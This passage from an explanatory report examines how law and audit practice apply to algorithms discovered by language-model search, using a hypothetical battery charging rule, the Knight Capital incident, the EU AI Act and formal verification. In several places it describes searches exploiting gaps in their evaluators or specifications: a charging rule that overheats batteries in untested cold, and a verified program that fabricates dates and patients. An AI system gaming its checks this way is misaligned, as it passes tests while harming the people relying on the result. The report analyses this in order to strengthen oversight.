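A larger problem is that the guidance may not cover the formula. SR 11-7 defined a model broadly enough to include methods based on mathematical techniques and assumptions. The 2026 definition requires a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. The loan formula probably still counts as a model, since estimating losses from past loans is a statistical exercise, but a discovered rule for ordering the bank's outgoing payments probably does not. The exclusion makes sense for a simple rule that somebody wrote and can explain, but it also leaves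 out discovered rules that have no theory because nobody devised them.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, including the language models that run the search. Banks are expected to choose suitable controls for whatever it excludes. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announces a plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, so the exclusion may not last.

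Under the guidance, banks should assess the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods. This suits discovered algorithms particularly well, since it would cover formulas found with the same evaluator.

### Testing and stopping a trading algorithm

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets binding rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. The firm then introduces it cautiously, with limits such as caps on the number and value of its orders. Each year the firm's risk managers write a validation report, which internal auditors examine and senior management approves. A firm that buys software from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting these duties.

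Very little of this depends on who wrote the algorithm, but two of the requirements assume an author. One is that the firm must ensure the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, but a search only selects code by its score. The evaluator in the earlier trading example rewarded absurd prices, so the firm could claim that those prices were intended, or at least not unintended. Auditors can clearly judge whether the firm met this requirement only if it wrote down beforehand what it would not accept, such as any price more than 10% from the last trade.

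The firm must also record who made each material change to its software and who approved it. For discovered code, the person listed as making the change would probably be the engineer who ran the search or copied the winning algorithm into the firm's files. An investigator could still start with that engineer, but should not expect them to know why the algorithm works as it does. The approver's name is as informative as it would be for any other code.

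The firm does not choose all of its own tests, which is a strength. Once a year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must run this test even if its engineers forgot about busy days. A similar rule requiring home batteries to be tested by charging them below freezing would have caught rule B, whatever the company had put in its evaluator.

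The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, which the European Commission calls "kill functionality". The firm can do this without understanding the algorithm. How much this helps depends on how quickly harm appears and whether stopping the algorithm prevents more of it. A trading firm can see its losses growing, but a battery owner may not notice a problem until a fire starts.

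None of these rules mentions AI. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors, who had been applying the rules differently (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual self-assessment. The briefing is not binding, but a firm that uses search would struggle to explain an assessment that never mentions the evaluator.

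### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A regulator can hold a company responsible for an algorithm without asking who wrote it, as the case of Knight Capital shows. Knight, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order-routing software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault back nine years.

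In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and a technician missed one of eight servers. When trading opened, that server ran the old function without its counter. It split 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, and 4 million of them went through.

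Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of trading directly on exchanges. It did not charge the firm with writing bad software, and its order does not name the programmers or the technician. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no automatic limit that stopped trading when the firm's total exposure grew too large. It also had no written procedure for a second person to check the installation, and no guidance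 on when to disconnect a faulty system. The chief executive's annual certificate was defective too, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply.

If a search had produced Power Peg, every one of these findings would still hold. Controls would arguably be needed even more, because Knight's staff at least knew what the old function was for and still misdiagnosed the fault. When nobody can explain a discovered algorithm, engineers have even more reason to disconnect it before investigating.

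In its order, the SEC also criticises how Knight responded to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders. The battery company would repeat this error if it added a cold test for rule B and left the evaluator for its scooters unchanged.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to pay for an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The consultant had to report to the regulator as well as to Knight, which made the review hard to ignore.

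The Knight case is a limited precedent. Knight settled without admitting the SEC's findings, so no court tested them, and the SEC could act only because a rule on trading controls already existed. Most companies that run discovered algorithms in warehouses or data centres are not subject to a comparable rule.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, which would give auditors evidence about how an algorithm behaved in use. The Act covers a discovered algorithm only if it is an "AI system". The definition requires a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Rule B doesn't infer anything in the ordinary sense of the word, so it may not meet this definition or California's similar one.

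The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the word "inference" broadly, covering the phase in which a system is built and techniques that derive algorithms from data. A feature such as inference can be present while developers build the system and absent once it is in use. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

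On this reading, there is a good case that rule B is an AI system. The guidelines exclude software that follows rules defined only by people, and no person defined rule B. They also list a spam filter as an example of an AI system, although training software derives the filter from labelled emails and the finished filter may never change again. The battery company could object that AlphaEvolve did the inferring and rule B is only its product, but that objection would apply equally to the spam filter.

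Other exclusions support the opposite conclusion. The guidelines exclude systems that use learned shortcuts to speed up established optimisation methods, and give the example of a satellite network that uses machine learning to allocate bandwidth and power. Google's scheduling rule and FM Logistic's routing rule do similar work. The guidelines also exclude classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules and do not learn from data. Rule B runs like a classical heuristic but came from a search over test results.

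Under the guidelines, rule B would most likely count as an AI system and the scheduling and routing rules would not. It is hard to find a principle behind that division. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argues that the examples lack an obvious underlying logic and that the guidelines magnify the Act's contradictions over rules written by people. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge who started from the Act's wording could easily decide that rule B is ordinary software.

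Whether a discovered formula counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act would matter most in cases like scoring loan applicants, because Annex III lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The bank will have to meet the Act's logging duty only if the formula is an AI system, even though the classification doesn't change how the formula treats applicants.

For home batteries, the label probably matters less. The European Commission notes that the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. An AI system inside a product is high-risk only if, among other conditions, it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states in a recital that a system meant solely to optimise performance has no safety function. The battery company would argue that rule B exists to shorten charging. Its opponents would reply that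 the search also required the rule to stay within the safe current, so performance was not the rule's only purpose.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, including logging, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Machinery now follows its own legislation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, so the logging duty would not directly cover a discovered rule in a forklift's controls.

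Even where the duty applies, it concerns the system's operation. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Such a log could record that a battery had charged at full current at ten degrees below zero, weeks before any fire, but not which temperatures the evaluator had covered. The Act's separate duty to prepare technical documentation is more useful here, because providers of high-risk systems must describe what the system is designed to optimise, which an adopter can answer from the evaluator. Providers must also give the rationale for key design choices, but much of a discovered algorithm has no such rationale.

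### Proving the code correct

Formal verification avoids the missing designer altogether. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. For the battery, the specification might be

*I*(*T*, *s*) ≤ *L*(*T*, *s*) for every *T* from −30 °C to 50 °C and every *s* from 0 to 1

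where *T* is the temperature, *s* is how full the battery is, *I* is the current the rule requests and *L* is the safe limit. A few hundred simulated charges would test a few hundred combinations of *T* and *s*. The proof covers all of them, including a night that nobody thought to simulate. Rule B could not pass, because it exceeds the limit in the cold. If another rule did pass, an auditor would not need to know whether an engineer or a language model had written it.

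A theorem prover can also serve as the evaluator in a search. Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, built such a system for a vehicle that delivers medical care. New devices have to join the vehicle's network without a programmer on board, so the search writes the code that translates each device's readings into a standard format for health records. A candidate scores 1 if the prover accepts it and 0 if not. Other software then translates the accepted program into the C programming language so it can run on the network.

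They tested it on a pulse oximeter, a device that clips to a finger and measures pulse and blood oxygen. All ten runs succeeded. On average, 37.4% of the programs the language models wrote passed the proof, but the share varied widely between runs. The first success took about ten minutes and cost 18 cents in model fees. A full run of 20 generations took 43 minutes and cost 87 cents. At those prices, cost is no reason to skip verification for a small, well-defined task like this one.

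Samplawski and Cobb also print one of the verified programs, which would be dangerous to use as it stands. The health-record format requires a patient and a time, but the oximeter's data contain neither, so the program dates every reading 1 January 1970 and assigns it to a placeholder called "Patient/example". The proof is sound, but it establishes only that the output always has the right format, which it does even with a made-up date.

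The program has another fault of the same kind. The oximeter reports either an oxygen level between 88 and 100 or the number 127, which is presumably a code for a failed reading. It also reports whether the reading is valid and whether there is a finger in the device. The program ignores both signals and copies the number, so a failed reading would enter the record as an oxygen saturation of 127%. Another part of the network might correct these errors before a doctor saw them. But the specification did not require the patient, time or reading to be correct, so the search did not favor programs that got them right.

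This is the same problem as the missing freezing test, but in a system with a perfect evaluator. A proof does not stop a search from exploiting gaps in what people asked for, but it makes those gaps easier to look for, because an auditor can read a one-page specification more closely than several hundred lines of code. Similarly, once volunteers had certified the Riemann proof, people had to judge only the statement.

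The auditor also has to trust everything between the proof and the running program. In the medical system, the theorem covers the program before its translation into C, so an error in the translator could undo the guarantee. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets companies use proofs in place of some tests, and DO-330 covers a translator whose output nobody checks.

Specifications are easiest to get right when the search is only meant to make existing code faster. The old version can then serve as the specification, and the proof has to show that the new version always gives the same results. This works for discovered circuits and sorting routines. It cannot work for the scheduling rule in Google's data centres or the charging rule in the battery, because in both cases the company ran the search to get different behaviour.

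Someone still has to supply the safe limit *L* for the charging rule. If an engineer set *L* from room-temperature measurements and assumed it held in the cold, the prover could certify rule B down to −30 °C.

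## Which records of the search to keep

If the safe limit in the battery's specification were wrong, every check that relies on it would miss the error, and the code would not show where the number came from. Investigators could trace it only if someone had recorded which measurements the engineer used. The same is true of most human decisions behind a discovered algorithm. Search software records some of these decisions automatically, but it misses most of the ones that matter after an accident.

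### What AlphaEvolve logs

According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the service stores the full source code of every candidate, its scores and the links to its parent programs. It also stores the configuration of each experiment (Google's term for one run of the search), which contains the problem statement, limits on time and number of candidates, and the choice of language models. Each candidate also has an automatically generated summary of what changed, and any short notes, called insights, that the adopter's evaluator returned with the score.

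This log doesn't include the evaluator, because the customer runs it and returns only the results. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* lists these results as an overall score, the separate scores and penalties behind it, and the insights. For rule B, Google's log would show a score of −48 and no violation. It would show the test temperatures only if the battery company's engineers had chosen to send them. If an engineer changed the evaluator halfway through a run, the log would show only different scores.

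The battery company could close much of this gap by having the evaluator return a digest of its own code and a digest of the test cases as an insight with every score. Google's log would then tie each score to a particular version of the tests. The search includes insights in later prompts to the language model, so the digests would clutter those prompts slightly, but two short strings should do no harm.

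The record of which language models were used has smaller gaps. An adopter can choose up to two models for an experiment. If it chooses none, the service uses a default, which Google changed on 29 September and 26 October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026). Existing experiments keep the model recorded in their configuration, but those created before 30 June 2026 without a chosen model have none recorded. Google Cloud's table of past defaults lists Gemini 2.5 Flash for that period. Google can edit or remove the table, so an adopter with an early experiment should save a copy. For experiments that use two models, the reference describes no field identifying which model wrote a given candidate.

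Parent links can also be incomplete. A link identifies the program that the model edited, but the prompt usually contains other programs too, and the model may have taken an idea from one of them. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source search system that keeps several separate populations of programs and copies good ones between them, erasing each copy's parent link. An adopter can reconnect a copy to its history by looking for an earlier program with the same digest. In some rounds a language model also rewrites the prompt, so the instructions that produced the winning program may not be the ones an engineer wrote.

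An adopter should not rely on Google to keep any of these records. The API reference gives no retention period for experiments. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives periods for some other products, such as seven days for Deep Research agent sessions, but does not list AlphaEvolve. Under Google Cloud's general contract terms, the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, customers can export their data during the contract and are responsible for their own backups. After the contract ends, Google allows a recovery period of up to 30 days and then deletes the data within 180 days, unless the law requires Google to keep it. The search log probably counts as customer data, so a battery company that switched to another search service could lose Google's copy within seven months of its contract ending.

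Exporting the log also makes it easier to audit. Users with Google's read-only viewer role cannot open experiments, so to read the original log, an auditor would need the same permissions as the people who run searches.

### Twelve records and a minimum set

The table lists twelve records an adopter could keep. The last column marks six that every adopter should keep, whatever the code does. "Both" means that Google's log contains the record and the adopter can have its own copy.

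| Record | Question it answers | Holder | Use in law or audit | Minimum set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement and its revisions | What did the adopter ask for? | Both | Google's defence that it followed instructions | No |
| Evaluator versions | What counted as a better program? | Adopter | Whether the adopter took reasonable care | Yes |
| Test cases | Which conditions did the tests cover? | Adopter | Whether the adopter tested for known hazards | Yes |
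| Environment | Can an outsider reproduce the scores? | Adopter | An auditor's own run of the tests | Yes |
| Models and settings | What generated the code? | Both | Finding other code from a faulty model | No |
| Lineage | Where did a particular line come from? | Both | Dividing responsibility between adopter and Google | No |
| Rejected candidates | Was a safer program available? | Both | Alternative designs in American law | No |
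| Held-out results | Did the code work on cases outside the search? | Adopter | Independent validation | Yes |
| Reviewer's reasons | Did anyone understand the code, or object to it? | Adopter | What the adopter knew before release | No |
| Release decision | Who approved the code, and on what evidence? | Adopter | Finding the guarantor | Yes |
| Digest of the deployed code | Which units run it? | Adopter | Recalls and updates | Yes |
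| Monitoring | Were there warnings before the accident? | Adopter | Duties after the sale | No |

Only the adopter holds the six records in the minimum set, so an adopter that keeps only an export of AlphaEvolve's complete log has none of them.

The evaluator and its test cases are on the list because nobody can reconstruct them from the winning code, and together they are the nearest thing to a specification. The adopter has to keep the versions used to select that code, which may not be the latest ones, since Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* advises customers to adjust the metrics after seeing the first results.

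The environment means the hardware, the versions of supporting software and the time limits. It affects which programs the search can select. *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* (Hoppe, Röhrig-Zöllner and Knechtges, 2026) describes a search at the German Aerospace Center for a program that chooses the order in which to combine large arrays of numbers, since a good order can save a great deal of arithmetic. Each candidate had 600 seconds to handle a set of small problems. The winning program produced slightly better orders than a standard method on small problems and far better ones on medium-sized problems, but it took too long to be practical on large ones. The time limit and the choice of test cases together led to a program that works only on smaller problems, which the researchers had not intended, and a record of the scoring formula alone would not have revealed this effect.

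When an adopter first sees a held-out result, they have to record when they saw it and how many earlier winners had failed the same test, because nobody can recalculate those facts later. An outsider with the program and the cases can recalculate the result itself.

The record of the release decision needs to include the approver's name, the date, the digest of the approved code, the evidence the approver saw and any unresolved objection. It can also include the guarantor's statement. Search services don't prompt anyone to write this down. The workflow in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* has no approval step, and it ends with taking the best program from the history tables and implementing it "directly into your system architecture". It also allows the customer to take a lower-ranked program that offers a better trade-off, so the scores alone may not identify which program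 the customer chose.

The digest of the deployed code links the other five records to the product.

The other six records are useful but easier to do without. The evaluator shows what the adopter wanted more exactly than the problem statement does, a later reviewer can read the code again, and the choice of model rarely explains an accident. Some products send no monitoring data, but a company that receives a warning should keep it with a note of its response. Leaving out rejected candidates is the hardest to defend because they may show that a safer program existed, so an adopter whose code could injure somebody should keep them as well.

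### Rerunning the tests and rerunning the search

Google Cloud tells customers to make their evaluators deterministic, so an auditor who has the program, the evaluator, the test cases and the environment can often reproduce a score exactly years later. But scores that measure speed vary with the machine and from one run to the next, so the adopter should record the results of several runs so that an auditor can tell normal variation from a false claim.

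Repeating the generation is usually impossible. Google Cloud's *Execute and monitor results* describes the search as "non-deterministic", and the model may no longer be available, because Google Cloud permanently deactivates retired models. In March 2026 it planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro exactly a year after its release, but by May it had postponed this to October at the earliest. AlphaEvolve no longer accepts Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was its default model until the end of June.

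A company can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, but repeated searches will still give different results. Hoppe and colleagues used such a model to run the same search 60 times with different random seeds, including 20 runs at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Only some of the runs produced a program that beat the standard method. They concluded that individual runs are highly random, although some patterns emerge across many runs. Rerunning a search can therefore show what kind of program a set-up tends to produce, but not how a particular program arose.

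Repeating the scoring is enough for most investigations, because what rule B does in the cold doesn't depend on which prompt led to it.

Neither kind of replay explains why the code works. Like code comments, the summaries that AlphaEvolve stores with its candidates don't prove the reason either, and they may leave out part of an edit. It is best to treat a summary as a suggestion and test it by undoing the change it describes and scoring the program again.

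The program from the German Aerospace Center shows how much work an explanation can take. The search had turned 4 lines of code into 164, including 21 lines of comments, none of which cited any literature. Hoppe and colleagues had to trace the method from scratch. Most of it was well known, but the program penalises certain steps by the smaller of two logarithms, where established methods in effect add the two. The researchers found no precedent for this and knew of no theoretical justification. They remarked that without the good results, one could regard the choice as an error.

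An adopter could replace the odd detail with the usual sum and rerun the tests. If the scores barely changed, the detail would probably be an accident of the search. If they fell, the adopter would know that the detail matters on these test cases, but not why. Either result would be worth recording, because the next engineer could use it to judge whether it is safe to tidy up that line.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

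After a fire, the company that holds the records has a motive to improve them. Digests can expose this if the company links its records in a chain:

*d*ₙ = H(*d*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the latest record, *d*ₙ₋₁ is the digest of the chain before it, and the function H computes a new digest from the two. Changing an old record changes every digest after it.

A chain kept entirely within the company proves little, because an employee who alters a record can recalculate the digests to match. Someone outside the company has to hold at least one digest. A timestamping service does this by signing the digest together with the date and time. The service sees only a short string, so it learns nothing about the tests.

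Suppose the battery company gets a timestamp on 3 March, the day it builds the firmware. After the fire, an engineer adds a test at −10 °C to the archived list and claims that rule B passed it. An expert can discover in seconds that the altered list no longer matches the digest from March. In the European Union, courts presume that a timestamp from an approved provider shows the correct time and that the data have not changed since, unless the other side proves otherwise.

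A timestamp doesn't show that a record was true when it was written. An engineer could enter a false result on 2 March and get a valid timestamp for it the next day. The company could also timestamp two different test lists and later disclose the more flattering one. This is harder if all its records belong to a single numbered chain, because a missing number would be noticeable. Google's log is a further check on the candidates and their scores, since the company would have to explain any difference between its copy and Google's.

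### Storage and retention

Klarna's search, with nearly 6,000 candidates, is a reasonable guide to the size of a large commercial search. Google Cloud recommends keeping the code in each candidate under about 5,000 lines. At 40 bytes a line, the candidates would take up

6,000 × 5,000 × 40 = 1,200,000,000 bytes

or 1.2 gigabytes before compression. Most candidates differ from their parents by only a few lines, so the compressed log would be much smaller. Even uncompressed, it would cost about $7 to store for 25 years at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what cloud companies charge. The largest search that AlphaEvolve allows has 100,000 candidates and would take up 20 gigabytes on the same assumptions.

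Test cases can be very large, especially if they come from months of activity in a data centre. If software generated them from random seeds, the adopter can keep the software and the seeds instead. The adopter has to store recorded data in full, or at least the part used to choose and check the winning algorithm.

The adopter has to keep these records long after the search, because the Product Liability Directive's ten-year limit runs separately for each battery. If the company runs its search in 2027 and sells the last battery with rule B in 2031, that battery's owner can bring a claim until 2041, fourteen years after the search, and the court case may take several more. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit would be 2056. A sensible rule is to keep the minimum set for ten years after the last sale or substantial modification, or 25 years if the product could cause an illness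 that is slow to appear, and in either case until any open claim has ended.

After fourteen years, the archived environment may not run on the computers of 2041, and the engineers who understood it will probably have left. The company should therefore also keep a plain text list of the conditions it tested and the results, which an investigator could read without running anything.

Some test cases contain personal data. A bank that searched for a loan formula would have tested it on real borrowers, and European data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. Defending against possible claims can be a legitimate reason to keep the data, but before the search the bank should remove names and any other details that the evaluator doesn't use. Removing them afterwards would change the digests.

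### Using the records to investigate the battery fire

Suppose the battery company kept all twelve records, and an investigator arrives a week after the fire. The investigator first needs to find out whether anyone at the company knew that fast charging in the cold is dangerous. The seed program, the charging rule that the company was already selling, contains a line that reduces the current below 5 °C, so somebody once knew, even if nobody on the search team did. The lineage shows that the line disappeared at candidate 2,314, in an edit summarized as "simplify control flow". The company needs this discovery to understand how it lost a precaution it had already taken and to look for others that the search removed, though the homeowner doesn't need it to win.

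The evaluator's history may then show who left out the cold test. If the first version included a charge at −10 °C and an engineer removed it in the third because it made each evaluation too slow, the record would give the engineer's name, the date and perhaps the reason. More likely, no version ever included such a test. In that case nobody removed it, and the history can show only who wrote and approved the list of tests. The investigator would have to ask them whether they had considered winter. If a Google engineer had helped write the list, the record should show that too.

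To find out whether the search had produced a safer program, the investigator adds a test at −10 °C and scores all 6,000 candidates again. Even if each one took ten minutes, about the longest evaluation that Google recommends, 30 machines would finish in 33 hours. Suppose that 140 candidates stay within the safe current and that the fastest charges the battery in 51 minutes, three minutes longer than rule B. In Texas, where claimants have to show an alternative design, that program could decide the case if it has no other serious fault. If no candidate passed, the company could tell the court, but this would be weak evidence that no rule could be both safe and fast, because the search had never rewarded safety in the cold.

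The release record shows that a manager approved rule B on 2 March after seeing its score and a good held-out result. Neither came with a range of temperatures, and an investigator can fairly ask the manager why. If the record also showed that an engineer had requested a cold-chamber test and the manager had refused it, the failure would be much more serious than an oversight.

The company also has to act before the next cold night. It uses the firmware digests to send the old rule to the 9,000 affected batteries, and records which ones confirm the update. Suppose 8,700 confirm it by morning. The other 300 are offline, and the company has to contact their owners by phone or letter.

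With only the minimum set, the investigator could still establish what the company tested, who approved the release and which batteries were dangerous. Showing that the company had once known about the hazard would be harder, though the old charging rule would still be in its repository. Nobody could tell whether the search had found a safer program unless Google still had its copy of the candidates.

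### Reasons to keep less

One good reason for companies to resist all this is secrecy. The evaluator and the test cases may be worth more to a competitor than rule B itself, which anyone can try to extract from a battery they buy. A competitor with the evaluator could repeat the search and perhaps find a better rule.

Courts routinely deal with trade secrets. An American judge can issue a protective order that lets only the lawyers and their experts see a document, and the Directive allows European courts to impose similar limits. The company can also place an encrypted copy in escrow with an independent firm, which releases it only in agreed circumstances, such as a court order. Escrow also preserves the records if the company goes bankrupt, as a small manufacturer could well do after several house fires. The company can publish the range of tested temperatures on a single page, so regulators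 and customers who only want to know that range don't need the evaluator.

A harder objection to answer is that the records may incriminate the company that keeps them. A claimant's lawyer hopes to find a log containing a safer candidate or a refused request for a cold test. But the law penalises companies that hide such evidence. In Europe, courts can then presume a defect under the Directive. In American federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company if it should have preserved them for litigation and intended to deprive the other side of them.

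Neither rule clearly applies to a company that never made the record. The European duty covers evidence the company has, and the American duty begins only when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company that routinely deletes its search logs a month after release, before any accident, may avoid both presumptions.

That company gains less than it might expect from destroying its records. The homeowner can still prove the defect by charging another battery in the cold. In the United States, a claimant can also demand Google's copy of the log, if it still exists. The company also loses its best evidence that it took reasonable care or that a fault came from Google's models. A company that tested thoroughly is therefore better off keeping its records, but one that tested badly may well be better off without them, so some adopters probably won't keep them voluntarily. Insurers and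 large customers could require the minimum set in their contracts, and regulators could require it for products that can injure people.

The expense and effort of keeping records are a weaker objection. Storage is almost free, and software can save the evaluator, the test cases and the digests automatically. Someone does have to spend perhaps an hour or two recording the release decision, and more time keeping an old environment working. For a routing rule that saves a warehouse a few minutes a day, the six minimum records are enough.

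The archive of 6,000 programs is meant to be searched after something has gone wrong, so nobody has to read it from beginning to end. This answers the last objection, that nobody will read the logs because they are even less inviting than the automatic emails that Knight Capital's staff did not act on. The approver should read the one-page statement of what the company tested, which should stay short so that a missing temperature is easy to notice.

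An unread archive may also turn out to be incomplete when somebody needs it. To guard against this, the company can once a year ask an engineer who was not involved in the search to reproduce the winning algorithm's score from the archive. If the engineer can't, a file is missing or the environment no longer works, and a colleague may still remember how to fix it.
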